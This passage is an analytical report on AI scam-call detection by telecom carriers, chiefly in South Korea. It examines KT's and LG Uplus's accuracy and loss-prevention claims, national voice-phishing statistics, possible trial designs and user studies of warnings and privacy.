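| LG Uplus, all alerts in ixi-O | Average month since November 2024 | – | 2,000 | 95% | – | Test method |
| LG Uplus, synthetic voices | First month, mid-2025 | – | 5,500 | – | 290 billion won | How many were scams |
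| All three carriers, voiceprint matching | Up to September 2026 | – | 5,782 | – | – | How many were criminals |

### KT's 90.3%

After two months of service, KT announced a "detection accuracy" of 90.3%, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. The percentage refers to 1,528 calls that the detector had marked "Caution" or "Danger". KT probably judged about 1,380 of them to be voice phishing and the other 148 to be legitimate.

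The 90.3% figure is a precision, so it does not measure how many scams the detector missed. It would be the same whether the detector caught 1,380 of 1,400 scams or 1,380 of 14,000.

The reported precision may also come from a favourable sample. The Korean report that Commsrisk quotes describes the 1,528 calls as "verifiable", which suggests that there were other alerts KT could not check. If there were 5,000 alerts in all, for example, the true precision could be anywhere from 28%, if every unchecked alert was wrong, to 97%, if every one was right.

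KT confirmed 392 of the calls as scams because the number was on the police blacklist or the caller was posing as a prosecutor or police officer. It did not explain how it classified the other 988 or so calls that it counted as correct. If only the 392 were scams, the precision would be 26%.

KT did not say how many honest calls it analysed in these two months, but a rough minimum for the false-positive rate is 1 honest call in 37,000. This assumes that the 14.6 million calls of the first half were spread evenly from the launch to the end of June, which would put about 5.5 million in the first two months, when there were 148 mistakes. The true rate is higher if any of the alerts that could not be checked were wrong, or if the service began with fewer users.

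A false alarm rate of 1 in 37,000 would be excellent. If 1 call in 10,000 is a scam, a rate of 1 in 11,000 is enough for half of all alerts to be right. But such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the laboratory tests, where Sim and Kim's Llama 3 model wrongly flagged about 10% of honest calls that resembled scams. KT may have set a very high threshold, which would make the detector miss more scams, or the 1,528 may be a small part of all the alerts.

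KT admitted that some normal calls about billing or collecting payments had set off false alarms, but Commsrisk pointed out that it was less specific about how often. KT planned to improve the model and update its whitelist, a list of numbers treated as safe. A whitelist is an easy way to prevent false alarms, but criminals can spoof the numbers on it.

KT said it would start sending its alerts to K-Bank, an online bank, in April 2025 so that the bank could suspend withdrawals. At a precision of 90.3%, about one alert in ten would be for a legitimate call.

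### What 91.6% cannot mean

KT's figure of 91.6% for the first half of 2025 looks like an improvement of 1.3 percentage points, measured on a far larger sample. Financial News reports it next to the 14.6 million calls, so readers may assume that the detector judged 91.6% of those calls correctly.

In that case it would have made 1.2 million mistakes. Since scams are so rare, nearly all of those would have been false alarms, and a detector that never alerted anyone would have made fewer mistakes. The 91.6% was almost certainly measured on a much smaller set of calls, again probably flagged ones.

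KT estimated that it had prevented 71 billion won in losses. If it again counted about 41 million won for each confirmed scam, it confirmed roughly 1,700 scams, or 1 in 8,400 of the calls analysed. If confirmed scams were still about a quarter of the alerts it checked, it checked about 6,800 alerts. That would be about one alert for every 2,100 calls, so most customers would rarely see one.

KT said it aimed for more than 95% accuracy over a year with version 2.0. When it launched version 3 in November 2026, the announcement, as reported by 차, described the new analysis of tone and speaking rate but included no accuracy figure. KT also planned to give each customer a report with a security score and a history of the protection they had received. Adding up these records across all customers would give the missing number of alerts.

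### Three counts from LG Uplus

LG Uplus's 95% figure comes from GSMA's *Case Study*, which doesn't describe the test method. It could be accuracy on balanced test calls, precision like KT's, or something else.

The detection counts have a similar problem. In one account, GSMA reports that LG Uplus detected more than 5,500 calls with manipulated voices within a month of launching its synthetic-voice detector. In the other, the company reports "approximately 5,500 detection instances per month", without mentioning synthetic voices. This monthly rate for the whole app apparently comes from the detector's first month. The first account gives an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month since ixi-O's launch in November 2024.

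If the conversation model raised its usual 2,000 alerts that month, most of the 5,500 synthetic-voice detections came from calls whose words did not trigger an alert. That would be at least 3,500 detections, even if every alert involved a synthetic voice. Some of these calls may have been scams that the conversation model missed. Others were probably automated calls from businesses, or human voices that sounded artificial after compression. The 2,000 is an average that includes the app's early months, so the true overlap could be larger.

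Voiceprint matching has produced far fewer alerts. By September 2026 customers of all three carriers had received 5,782 warnings of a criminal's voice, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (2026). That is about 410 a month since KT launched the feature in July 2025.

The small number of warnings limits how many false matches there could have been. At its pace in early 2025, KT alone would have analysed about 39 million calls in those 14 months. If the carriers compared the voice on every call, they wrongly matched no more than about 1 honest call in 6,700, even if every warning was wrong. The carriers evidently chose a strict threshold for a match.

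### Billions of labelled and blocked calls

Carriers that judge a call before the customer answers publish much larger totals.

| Operator | Period | Calls | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airtel, India | Since September 2024 | 98.4 billion | Flagged |
| T-Mobile, United States | 2023 | 19.8 billion | Identified or blocked |
| Bell, Canada | May 2025 to June 2026 | 426 million and 113 million | Labelled and blocked |
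| SK Telecom, South Korea | 2025 | 250 million | Blocked |
| O2, UK | January to March 2026 | 226 million | Flagged |
| EE, UK | Up to 2026 | 175 million and 61 million | Flagged and blocked |
| BT landlines, UK | First months of the service | 17.7 million and 2.4 million | Identified as spam and blocked as scams |
| Telstra, Australia | Since early 2025 | More than 30 million | Flagged |
| All Australian carriers | January to March 2026 | More than 109 million | Blocked |

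The reported totals count different things, so they can't be ranked. T-Mobile (2024) combines calls it identified with calls it stopped. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), in a letter to AT&T's chief executive, also uses a combined total, crediting American wireless carriers with blocking, labelling or identifying 45 billion scam calls. Most of the totals also include ordinary nuisance calls.

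Carriers that publish counts of both blocked calls and warnings block less often than they warn. Bell blocked 21% of the calls it acted on, compared with 26% at EE (calculated from figures in GB News' *EE upgrades 'triple-lock' scam protection for your phone at no extra cost*) and 12% on BT's landlines (calculated from figures in TelecomDrive). This fits the earlier calculation that a carrier should be much surer before it blocks a call than before it warns about one, though the shares also depend on what kinds of calls each network receives.

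Airtel's total of 98.4 billion flagged calls puts a rough ceiling on its false-positive rate. At the 2.5 billion calls a day it processed at launch, its network has carried about 2 trillion calls since September 2024, and the flagged calls are about 5% of those. The false-positive rate therefore cannot have been much above 5%, even if every flagged call was honest, unless the count stopped well before December 2026. That ceiling is too loose to be reassuring. If a tenth of the flagged calls were honest, Airtel would still have mislabeled nearly 10 billion calls.

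Changes in these totals are just as hard to interpret. SK Telecom blocked 119% more calls in 2025 than in 2024, and Digital Today (2026) reports that the company attributed its results to active use of AI, including a model that blocks suspicious numbers nobody has reported yet. T-Mobile's total fell by 51% in 2023, which it credited to government action and improvements to its network. Both companies present these opposite changes as successes, but either could result from a change in the number of scam calls, the quality of the detector or its threshold.

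The Australian regulator's totals are ambiguous in the same way. ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2025) counts more than 2.7 billion scam calls blocked from July 2022 to September 2025, or about 69 million a month. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was about 36 million a month (ACMA, 2026). Scammers may have made fewer calls to Australia or found routes that the filters did not cover.

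Commsrisk's *South Korea's Biggest Telco Blocked Over a Billion Calls and SMS Messages* (2026) compares SK Telecom with Telstra and finds that they now block a similar number of calls per customer, although Telstra reached that level more gradually. SK Telecom blocked 3.4 text messages for every call it blocked, while Telstra blocked 0.44. The article attributes this to differences in traffic or filters, but the totals alone can't show which. It also cites Endre Syvertsen, a fraud specialist at the Norwegian company Telenor Linx, who called the growth in blocking "not sustainable" and a threat to the industry's reputation.

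O2's finding that customers answer labelled calls 42% less often, and that those calls are 89% shorter, comes closer to measuring effect. But the same two percentages appear in Virgin Media O2's *AI flagging 50 million scam and nuisance calls every month to O2*, from 2025, when the service had flagged 150 million calls. By March 2026, it had flagged more than a billion, and monthly labels had risen from 50 million to 70 million. Virgin Media O2's *Scam Index* (2026) puts the total at 1.1 billion by the end of that quarter. Both percentages are unlikely to have stayed exactly the same over a year in which many more customers gained access, so the company has probably repeated an early measurement.

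Whether a label is wrong also depends on its wording. Telstra's phones can show "Potential Fraud", "Suspicious Calling Pattern" or "Unverified Overseas Call", according to Telstra Wholesale's *Detecting scam and fraud to improve online safety*. If a customer's aunt calls from abroad and her number cannot be checked, "Unverified Overseas Call" is true but "Potential Fraud" would be false. Calculating a meaningful error rate would therefore require splitting Telstra's total of 30 million flagged calls by label.

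### What a "prevented loss" assumes

KT calculated its 16 billion won figure by multiplying the 392 confirmed calls by the government's average loss per voice-phishing case in 2024, about 41 million won (roughly $29,000). This assumes that each of the 392 people would have lost the average amount without the alert and lost nothing with it.

The average comes from cases in which the scam had worked well enough for police to record it. Many people who receive a scam call hang up or never believe the story, and some who do believe it will ignore an alert. A better estimate would be

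loss prevented = *n* × *v* × *a* × *L*

where *n* is the number of scam calls flagged, *v* the share of those customers who would otherwise have paid, *a* the share of these whom the alert stopped, and *L* the average loss. KT's method sets both *v* and *a* to 1. Suppose instead that 1 in 20 customers would have paid and that the alert stopped half of them. The 392 alerts would then have saved about 10 people and 400 million won, a fortieth of KT's figure.

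KT was cautious in leaving out the other 988 or so calls that it also judged to be scams. Including them on the same assumptions raises the estimate to 1.4 billion won, which is still less than a tenth of the claim.

LG Uplus's claim of 290 billion won for 5,500 synthetic voices looks even less plausible. It comes to about 53 million won per detection, close to the 2025 national average of about 54 million won per case (23,360 cases and 1.26 trillion won, according to police totals reported by ZDNet Korea). LG Uplus therefore seems to have counted every synthetic voice as a fraud with an average loss.

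South Korea lost about 107 billion won a month to voice phishing in the first half of 2025. LG Uplus, one of the country's three carriers, claimed to have prevented nearly three times that amount in a single month, counting only customers who used its app. Its 5,500 detections were also almost three times the number of voice-phishing cases that police recorded nationwide in an average month of 2025. Such numbers are possible if attempts vastly outnumber successful frauds, but then most of the detected attempts would have failed anyway, and multiplying detections by the average loss would overstate the amount prevented.

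The assumption is less far-fetched for SK Telecom's work with police on malicious apps, which involved finding criminals' servers and the customers whose phones were contacting them. The two jointly announced that they had protected 643 people in three months, which they equated to 163.8 billion won a year (Choi, 2026, *SKT and National Police Agency Use AI to Block Voice Phishing*). That is about 64 million won per person if the pace continued for a year. Someone whose phone already has a gang's app on it is much closer to losing money than someone who has just answered a call, so *v* is higher. But this evidence supports tracking servers rather than analysing conversations.

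Australian estimates vary even more. The carrier TPG Telecom diverted more than 280,000 scam calls to Apate.ai's talking machines, and GSMA's *Apate.ai* puts the losses prevented at more than $7.6 million. That is about $27 a call, roughly a thousandth of KT's figure. Talking machines and warnings work differently, but most of the gap must come from the assumed share of calls that would have ended in a payment. Optus, a rival carrier, credited its Call Stop platform with saving customers "up to $250 million", according to Cyber Daily's *Optus says its anti-scam measures have saved Australians from losing* (2024). Because this figure is a maximum, no later loss figure could contradict it.

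A carrier could replace the assumptions with a trial, switching the detector on for a random half of willing customers and later comparing reported losses in the two halves. The difference would be the effect of the alerts. The trial would have to be large. If 1 customer in 2,000 fell victim each year, a million customers in each half would mean about 500 victims a year without the detector, and a reduction of a fifth, to 400, would be large enough to distinguish from chance. Withholding warnings that might protect someone's savings raises an ethical objection, though carriers already do this for a while when they introduce a feature in stages.

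### Honest callers with the wrong label

KT's admission about billing calls is the clearest acknowledgement of false alarms by an operator of in-call detection. Carriers that block or label calls before they are answered have also acknowledged the problem, mostly in instructions and small print. When T-Mobile introduced scam blocking in 2017, it warned customers that the feature "may inadvertently block desired calls" (Pressman, 2017, *How T-Mobile Plans to Block Phone Scammers and Crooks*). T-Mobile's *Scam Shield* page invites customers to report safe calls that may have been blocked by mistake. In Britain, Ofcom's *What to do about a scam call, text or message* tells the public that warnings from phones, apps and providers "are not always right".

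Connection Technologies' *iPhone Spam Likely* (2026), a guide from a British vendor, warns that networks flag legitimate businesses when their call volumes jump, complaints rise or a number's history looks suspicious. The guide gives no count of such cases, and the vendor may benefit from businesses' anxiety about them. But the triggers it lists match the inputs that carriers say they use.

Customer reports will reveal only some of these mistakes, because a customer who ignores a labelled call may never find out that it came from the clinic. Honest callers who are blocked can complain if the network tells them. Since March 2025, TPG has played blocked callers a recorded message saying that the call did not arrive and giving a reference to quote to their own provider, according to 1Stream's *telstra spam protect*. Bell plays a busy tone, which gives callers no sign that they were blocked.

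TPG also had to plan for honest callers who reached Apate.ai's bots by mistake. According to GSMA, its "false positive escape" process restored such calls in under 20 seconds. Some callers, such as an elderly relative or a busy surgeon, may still hang up before then because they hear a stranger's voice.

Britain's Scam Signal, the service for banks, is unusual in having a published false-alarm figure, the 3:1 ratio. GSMA's *Scam Signal* adds that the service covers 85% of UK mobile users and has improved banks' detection rates by "up to 40%". The 40% figure is difficult to use without the starting rate. A bank that caught half of all such frauds might now catch 70% if the improvement is relative, or 90% if it is in percentage points.

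### Checks by outside bodies

The companies themselves produced the accuracy and savings figures above, sometimes jointly with police. The Canadian regulator's review of Bell was an outside check, but it covered the older blocking system, not the labels Bell's customers now see.

South Korea's privacy regulator spent ten months with KT and the National Forensic Service examining how to use criminals' voices. According to ZDNet Korea, the review dealt with data protection, specifically whether anyone could reconstruct a voice from the stored features and whether the comparison stayed on the phone. The regulator won a presidential award in November 2026 for supporting these services. The ZDNet Korea article also reports worries that detectors will raise alarms on normal calls or miss dangerous ones.

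Common tests are beginning to appear for one narrow part of scam-call detection. On 4 December 2026, South Korea's telecommunications standards association, TTA, adopted a method for testing watermarks in AI-generated speech, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다* (2026). A watermark is a hidden signal that speech software adds to its output so that a detector can later identify the speech as AI-generated. The standard tests whether a detector can still find the signal after noise or a loss of sound quality, so carriers can compare watermarking products under the same conditions. It does not test whether a system recognises a scam, and it would not help against a gang whose software adds no watermark.

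An auditor could estimate a live detector's precision to within three percentage points from a random sample of about 400 alerts, if the true figure is near 90%. KT's 1,528 calls would have been more than enough if KT had chosen them at random and someone independent had classified them. The auditor could then estimate the false-positive rate by dividing the total number of wrong alerts by the number of honest calls analysed.

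Recall is harder to measure. Police could ask each victim whether a detector was running during the call and whether it raised an alert, but this would miss people whom an alert saved. Suppose a detector flags 800 of 1,000 calls that would otherwise succeed, and half of the 800 people heed the warning. Police then meet 600 victims, of whom 400 received an alert, so the apparent recall is 67% although the true recall is 80%.

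On-device analysis makes all of these checks harder, because an auditor cannot replay a call that never left the phone. A blacklisted number or the customer's memory of what the caller wanted may help classify some calls, but many honest and fraudulent calls will remain unclassified. LG Uplus's recordings from consenting customers would let an outsider listen and decide which calls were scams, though those customers may not receive the same mix of calls as everyone else.

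## National fraud statistics before and after the roll-out

Operators can count their alerts, but only national records can show whether fewer people are losing money. South Korean police count reported voice-phishing cases and the money lost in them, whether or not a detector flagged the call.

Police recorded 12,554 voice phishing cases from October 2025 to July 2026, 39.9% fewer than the 20,900 in the same ten months a year earlier. Losses fell by 43.2%, from 1,113.7 billion won to 632.4 billion (about $460 million), according to 박's *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓* (2026). The year-on-year drop in losses grew over time, reaching 74.9% in July 2026, according to Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%*.

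### Checking the series

These totals come from several announcements, so it matters whether they count the same cases. The Financial News' *Voice Phishing Losses Near 1 Trillion Won* (2025) gives 18,746 cases for January to September 2025, which leaves 4,614 of the year's 23,360 for the last quarter. Adding the 7,940 cases that 이데일리 reports for January to July 2026 gives exactly 12,554. The losses also add up, allowing for rounding.

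The same kind of subtraction gives monthly averages for shorter periods. The totals come from The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026), Digital Today's *voice phishing incidents losses fall for fourth straight month*, The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Strict Action Against Livelihood Crimes* and 이's *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* (2026).

| Period | Cases per month | A year earlier | Change |
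|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,226 | 1,824 | −33% |
| November and December 2025 | 1,694 | 2,184 | −22% |
| January 2026 | 1,494 | 1,952 | −23% |
| February to April 2026 | 1,082 | 2,105 | −49% |
| May to July 2026 | 1,067 | 2,146 | −50% |
| August and September 2026 | 697 | 2,020 | −66% |

The October figure probably overstates the early progress. The week-long Chuseok holiday fell in October in 2025 and in September in 2024, and scammers posing as bank employees have less reason to call when banks are closed. Cases rose again in November and December before the larger drop in February.

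In-call detection became a basic function of Samsung phones and the three carriers' call apps in December 2025, according to Money Today. A drop two months later would fit a gradual release through updates. But LG Uplus had offered the feature since November 2024 and KT since January 2025, and losses still reached a record in 2025. Perhaps too few customers used the early versions to affect the national total.

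### The choice of baseline

The year before the fall was exceptionally bad. Losses jumped by 47% in 2025, from 854.5 billion won to 1,257.8 billion, according to ZDNet Korea. The fall looks quite different against other years, as these monthly averages show:

| Baseline | Loss per month, billion won | October 2025 to July 2026 (63.2) | January to September 2026 (46.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same months a year earlier | 111.4 and 109.6 | −43% | −57% |
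| 2024 | 71.2 | −11% | −35% |
| 2023 | 37.3 | +70% | +25% |
| 2021 | 64.5 | −2% | −28% |

Against the 2024 average, the 43% fall is 11%. The newer figures are better but still above the 2023 level. Losses had already fallen from 774.4 billion won in 2021 to 447.2 billion in 2023. Investigators attributed this 42% drop to their work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Two Years Since the Launch of the Voice Phishing Joint Task Force*. It came before LG Uplus launched ixi-O, so South Korea has had a fall of this size without the new detectors. Losses then nearly doubled in 2024. The recent fall was faster, though, taking months instead of two years.

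Case numbers look more favourable than losses. In the ten months to July 2026, cases occurred at an annual rate of about 15,000, lower than any annual total from 2019 to 2023 in The Asia Business Daily's *Annual Average Loss from Voice Phishing Hits 620 Billion Won*. But the average loss per case was about 50 million won, compared with 24 million in 2023.

The average loss also depends on the type of scam. In 2025, it was about 74 million won in impersonation cases and 27 million in fake loan cases. Fake loan cases fell from 30,448 in 2019 to 10,037 in 2025, while cases of scammers impersonating prosecutors, banks and other institutions rose from 3,384 in 2016 to 13,323 in 2025. These counts come from the National Police Agency's *Voice phishing statistics* (2021), which the agency updates every year. If detectors or arrests stop impersonators in particular, losses will fall faster than cases.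 They did so in the first nine months of 2026, when the average loss fell from 53 million won to 45 million.

### What else began in the same months

The government announced a package of measures in August 2025 and introduced most of them within a few months:

- In September and October, a joint police response team started taking reports around the clock. It now answers 98% of calls, up from about 60%.
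- In October, banks, carriers and investigators began sharing data on suspected fraud through a common platform.
- Police stepped up operations against gangs abroad, especially in Cambodia. They caught 405 members of scam organisations overseas between October and July and brought 274 suspects back to South Korea.
- On 24 November, carriers began emergency suspension of phone numbers used in scams.
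- In December, in-call detection became a basic function on many phones.

The government also introduced systems to block malicious links, text messages sent from faked numbers, and malicious apps on Android phones.

**Emergency suspension** stops a number from making or receiving calls for seven days. Police, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the carriers and Samsung run it. Cutting off a number used to take two or three days and now takes less than ten minutes. By early September 2026 they had suspended 115,088 numbers, or about 400 a day. Stopping incoming calls matters in cases like Jinju, where the victim rang a number that the fake courier had given out, because the next victim who dials that number can't get through. The accounts of the September announcement give no count of numbers suspended by mistake.

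**The data platform** lets banks share information about fraud, because a single bank has seen only a limited number of past frauds (Financial Services Commission, *Authorities Propose Plans to Set Up Anti-vishing Platform Using Artificial Intelligence Analytics*, 2025). By the end of July 2026, members had shared 463,000 pieces of information. The Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over joint meeting on anti-voice phishing measures* (2026) estimates that this prevented scams worth 66.4 billion won. Losses fell by 481 billion won over the same ten months, so even if the estimate is right, the platform accounts for only about a seventh of the fall.

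Stopping a fraudulent transfer protects victims better than freezing the money afterwards. Banks froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, but the share of losses that victims got back fell from 35.9% to 26.3%, according to *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야* (최, 2026). Criminals had often already moved the money to another account or into cryptocurrency. The banks' own monitoring was also catching more fraud, and the five largest banks confirmed twice as many cases in 2025 as in 2024, according to The Korea Times.

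The decline in phishing began before emergency number suspension and December's wider roll-out of in-call detection, so neither can have started it, though either could have deepened it in 2026. On the day emergency suspension began, the head of the National Office of Investigation told reporters that phishing had declined since October. He attributed the decline to the response team and the return of suspects from Cambodia (Jang, 2025, *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October*).

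Since then, officials have credited different measures in different months. In August 2026, police credited AI that filters suspicious numbers and a crackdown on relay devices. In September, they credited 24-hour advice and early blocking of numbers, according to 이데일리's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어…24시간 상담·번호 선제차단 효과* (2026). In October, the government emphasised cooperation between agencies and blocking criminals' money. All of these probably helped, but officials cited the same national fall each time, which doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

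When cases fall nationwide, a single measure can look more effective than it was. Toss Bank, an online bank, and the police ran a fraud-prevention programme that taught 3,426 people at 70 institutions over five months. Cases in the areas where it operated fell by 52.9% between June and September 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, according to *보이스피싱 52.9% 증발”...토스뱅크·경찰청 합작 ‘동네 베테랑’의 위력* (지, 2026). But cases in the whole country fell by 56% between May and September, so the areas with the programme may have done no better than those without it.

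### Losses that police count separately

South Korean police count investment chat rooms, romance scams, fake side jobs and bogus bulk orders as "new types of scam", separately from voice phishing. Losses to these scams rose from 143.8 billion won in the last quarter of 2024 to 332.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Action*. Voice-phishing losses fell by 66 billion won over the same period, but combined losses rose by 26%.

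Some gangs may have switched from voice phishing to investment and romance scams, but the figures are not proof of this, because those scams might have grown anyway. Carriers have more difficulty detecting them because the criminals use a call or text only for first contact and then move to a messaging app. By contrast, 최 reports that 94% of the voice phishing in the first eight months of 2026 reached victims by phone or text.

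The new types have also begun to decline. Losses fell to 293.8 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, and from 101.8 billion in April to 68.7 billion in May. Police attribute this to blocking social media accounts and fake apps, and to bringing back suspects from abroad. If arrests abroad reduced these scams, which mostly take place in messaging apps, they probably reduced phone scams too, so in-call detection would account for less of the fall in voice phishing.

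### Singapore and Japan

Fraud has also fallen in Singapore, whose police emphasise other measures. The country recorded 24.8% fewer scams and cybercrimes in 2025 than in 2024, and the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) suggests that anti-scam strategies and public education played a part. That total covers far more than phone calls, so it is not directly comparable with the Korean one. Korean losses rose by 47% in 2025, when LG Uplus and KT already offered in-call detection, so a crude comparison of the two countries would make the technology look harmful.

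Japan has relied heavily on restricting calls. Its telephone customers suspended international calling on about 480,000 lines in 2025, roughly 410,000 more than in 2024. Two anti-fraud apps that the police recommend had been downloaded 1,142,800 times by the end of May 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *「国民を詐欺から守るための総合対策2.0」の取組状況の概要*. Yet Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department provisionally recorded 3,138 fraud cases in the first half of 2026, up 16% from 2,694. That total covers only the capital and includes investment and romance scams on social media, where blocking calls does little. Cases might also have risen further without the restrictions.

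### Designs that could isolate in-call detection

Neither the Korean government nor the carriers accompanied the figures above with a comparison between people who had in-call detection and similar people who did not. Such a study need not be expensive, because the police already record victims and the carriers know who has the feature.

A staggered roll-out lets researchers compare customers who got the feature early with those who got it late. Suppose voice phishing falls from 50 to 30 victims per 100,000 customers at a carrier that has just introduced detection, and from 50 to 35 at one that hasn't. Arrests and number suspensions helped customers of both carriers, so detection accounts for only the difference between 35 and 30, a reduction of about 14%, rather than the 40% found by comparing the first carrier's figures before and after.

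Comparing customers with and without scam detection works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Phone makers offer detection only on certain models, which could supply well-matched groups. For example, outside the United States, Google's Scam Detection works on the Pixel 9 but not the Pixel 8, and the owners of the two phones are probably similar. The comparison could still exaggerate the benefit if gangs that meet more resistance from one group call the other more often. It could also understate the benefit if customers whose phones warn them report scammers' numbers, because suspending those numbers protects everybody.

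Comparing detector users with non-users who were also targeted accounts for differences in exposure to scam calls. Carriers could take the numbers that police have suspended, find every customer those numbers had called, and compare the share who lost money with and without a detector. But people who turn on a scam detector may be more careful in the first place. Suppose such calls cause losses for 1 in 1,000 careful people and 4 in 1,000 others. If 80% of users are careful and only 40% of non-users are, a detector that does nothing will appear to cut fraud by 43%. Researchers can adjust for age or past fraud reports, but they have no direct measure of caution.

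**Randomised invitations** avoid this problem because chance decides who is invited. SK Telecom's detector and Google's are both off by default, so either company could send a random half of its customers a message asking them to turn it on. Everyone could still use the feature, which answers the objection that an ordinary trial withholds warnings from some people. Researchers would then compare everyone who received the message with everyone who didn't, whether or not they turned the detector on.

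Suppose 5 million customers are invited to use the detector and another 5 million are not, and the normal risk of fraud is 1 in 2,000 a year. If 30% of the invited customers and 10% of the others use the detector, the invitation adds 1 million users, who would normally suffer about 500 frauds a year. If 2,200 invited customers and 2,400 others become victims that year, the invitation prevented 200 frauds, so the detector stopped 40% of the 500. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 130. With only 1 million customers in each group, the expected gap would be 40 and chance could easily produce one of 60, so a pilot that small could not show whether the detector works.

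## Studies of how people respond to warnings and to being monitored

A trial with random invitations would show how much fraud a detector prevents, but not why some frauds still succeed. Some customers never switch the detector on, and others hear the alert but stay on the line because they trust the caller more than the alert. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with small groups and never with a real scammer on the line.

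### Feeling wiretapped by an app that works only on the phone

Park and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, studied whether people would tolerate an on-device scam detector. They installed a prototype on the phones of 30 Android users aged 19 to 53. The app ran a speech recogniser and a scam classifier during calls for half of the participants and did nothing for the rest. Participants did not know which group they were in.

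Each participant spent 20 minutes browsing and chatting, 20 minutes watching a video and 20 minutes playing a game, and took a ten-minute call during each activity. The calls contained harmless conversation because the researchers did not want to expose anyone to a scam. Participants rated their phone's heat, freezes and crashes on a five-point scale, once immediately after each call and once during a period without a call.

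Most participants gave the same ratings each time. The clearest difference was in the average rating for heat during the game, which fell by 0.67 points with the models running and by 0.20 without them. Overall satisfaction barely changed, so the load that Park and colleagues measured on a 2017 Samsung seems to matter less to users than the measurements suggest.

In group interviews afterwards, the researchers explained that the analysis stays on the phone, but five participants still had privacy concerns. The paper's title seems to combine remarks by two of them. One knew that the app only converted speech to text on the phone, but was "somewhat concerned about privacy" and probably wouldn't use it. The other said that "if I exaggerate a bit, it might feel like being wiretapped". That remark is milder than the title.

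Park and colleagues think such participants may not fully understand on-device processing. That may be true of some, but a third participant accepted that the transcription might be harmless and still found it unpleasant, which is a feeling rather than a factual mistake. Local analysis also doesn't guarantee that every privacy promise can be trusted, and LG Uplus has since had a data leak.

The other misunderstanding was about risk. Thirteen participants were confident that they were too young to fall for voice phishing, and five of them said they would not use the app themselves. Yet the victim who sent a fake prosecutor 97 million won in eight minutes was in their thirties. All seven participants who wanted to install the app had nearly fallen for a scam or knew someone scammers had targeted.

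Park and colleagues suggest that an app should state on screen, while it runs, that it is processing the call locally, and show when it deletes the data. They also want governments to certify and audit apps that handle calls. Another proposal is to personalize warnings, for example by telling customers who often discuss money by phone that they might mistake a scam for an ordinary call about a transfer. This would require the app to keep a record of what its owner talks about, which could worsen the feeling of being wiretapped.

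The study did not test these ideas, and none of the participants saw a scam warning. It also excluded people aged 65 and over, although 17 participants said they would recommend the app to people they considered vulnerable, such as older relatives.

### An alert while the prosecutor is talking

One KAIST participant's mother suspected voice phishing during the call but stayed on the line because she was afraid of what would happen if she was wrong. A warning that only raises doubt may therefore not be enough to make someone hang up.

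In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Korean National Police Agency, tested how warnings affect people's suspicion of a caller. They told 98 participants that the caller might be genuine or a scammer, then presented, in sound and text, 40 lines of a script in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. One group received no alert. A second received a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. At every stage, the third group saw a prediction of what the caller would say next, so that they could check the software's judgement against the conversation.

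These are the average suspicion ratings at each stage:

| Stage of the call | No alert | One alert | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a criminal case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller explains the listener's alleged role | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
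| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed significantly only at the last two stages. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between one alert and none, and concluded that a single alert raises awareness only briefly. But that comparison appears to cover the whole call, including three stages before the alert. By the end, people who received one alert were 1.2 points more suspicious than those who received none. With about 30 people per group, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 40 experiments.

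The gap between one alert and continuous predictions was 0.1 points at the end of the call, which is too small to be meaningful. The experiment is decent evidence that warning people when the caller demands financial details helps, but weak evidence that explanations help more than a well-timed alert. Explanations might help earlier in the call, but the differences there could be due to chance.

The participants knew that the call might be a scam, so they were suspicious from the start. They had no money at stake, and the researchers measured suspicion, not whether anyone would have hung up. A victim who believes that a prosecutor is about to detain them may react quite differently.

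Reading text while listening is also closer to using a speakerphone than to holding a phone against the ear. A customer with the phone against the ear can't see a pop-up, which is a good reason to add sound and vibration to alerts, as SK Telecom and Google do. Neither Park and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared these signals, so their studies do not show which one a frightened person is most likely to notice. Google's phones also beep during monitored calls when nothing is wrong, so customers have to learn to tell that beep from the alarm.

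Some warnings come too late to work. LG Uplus (2025), in *서울경찰청과 공조해 보이스피싱 피해 막았다*, describes a visit by its staff and Seoul police in February 2025 to a customer whose phone was redirecting every call to a gang. The customer thought the real police officers were members of the gang and was about to transfer a large sum. The visitors had to take the customer to a police station to prove who they were. A pop-up would have been unlikely to convince this customer, which is a reason to warn people before a gang controls how they check its story.

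### How older people check a caller's story

Researchers at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago tested how older people respond to a scam when no detector warns them. Posing as an invented government agency, they contacted 644 people, whose average age was 85.6, and told them that their personal details might have leaked. According to Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?*, 68.5% ignored the approach, 15.1% engaged but were sceptical, and 16.4% fell for it, so more than half of those who engaged were taken in. People without cognitive impairment were also at risk. Jackson (2023), in *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults*, reports that awareness of scams is the best protection, which suggests that even a general warning before any call might help.

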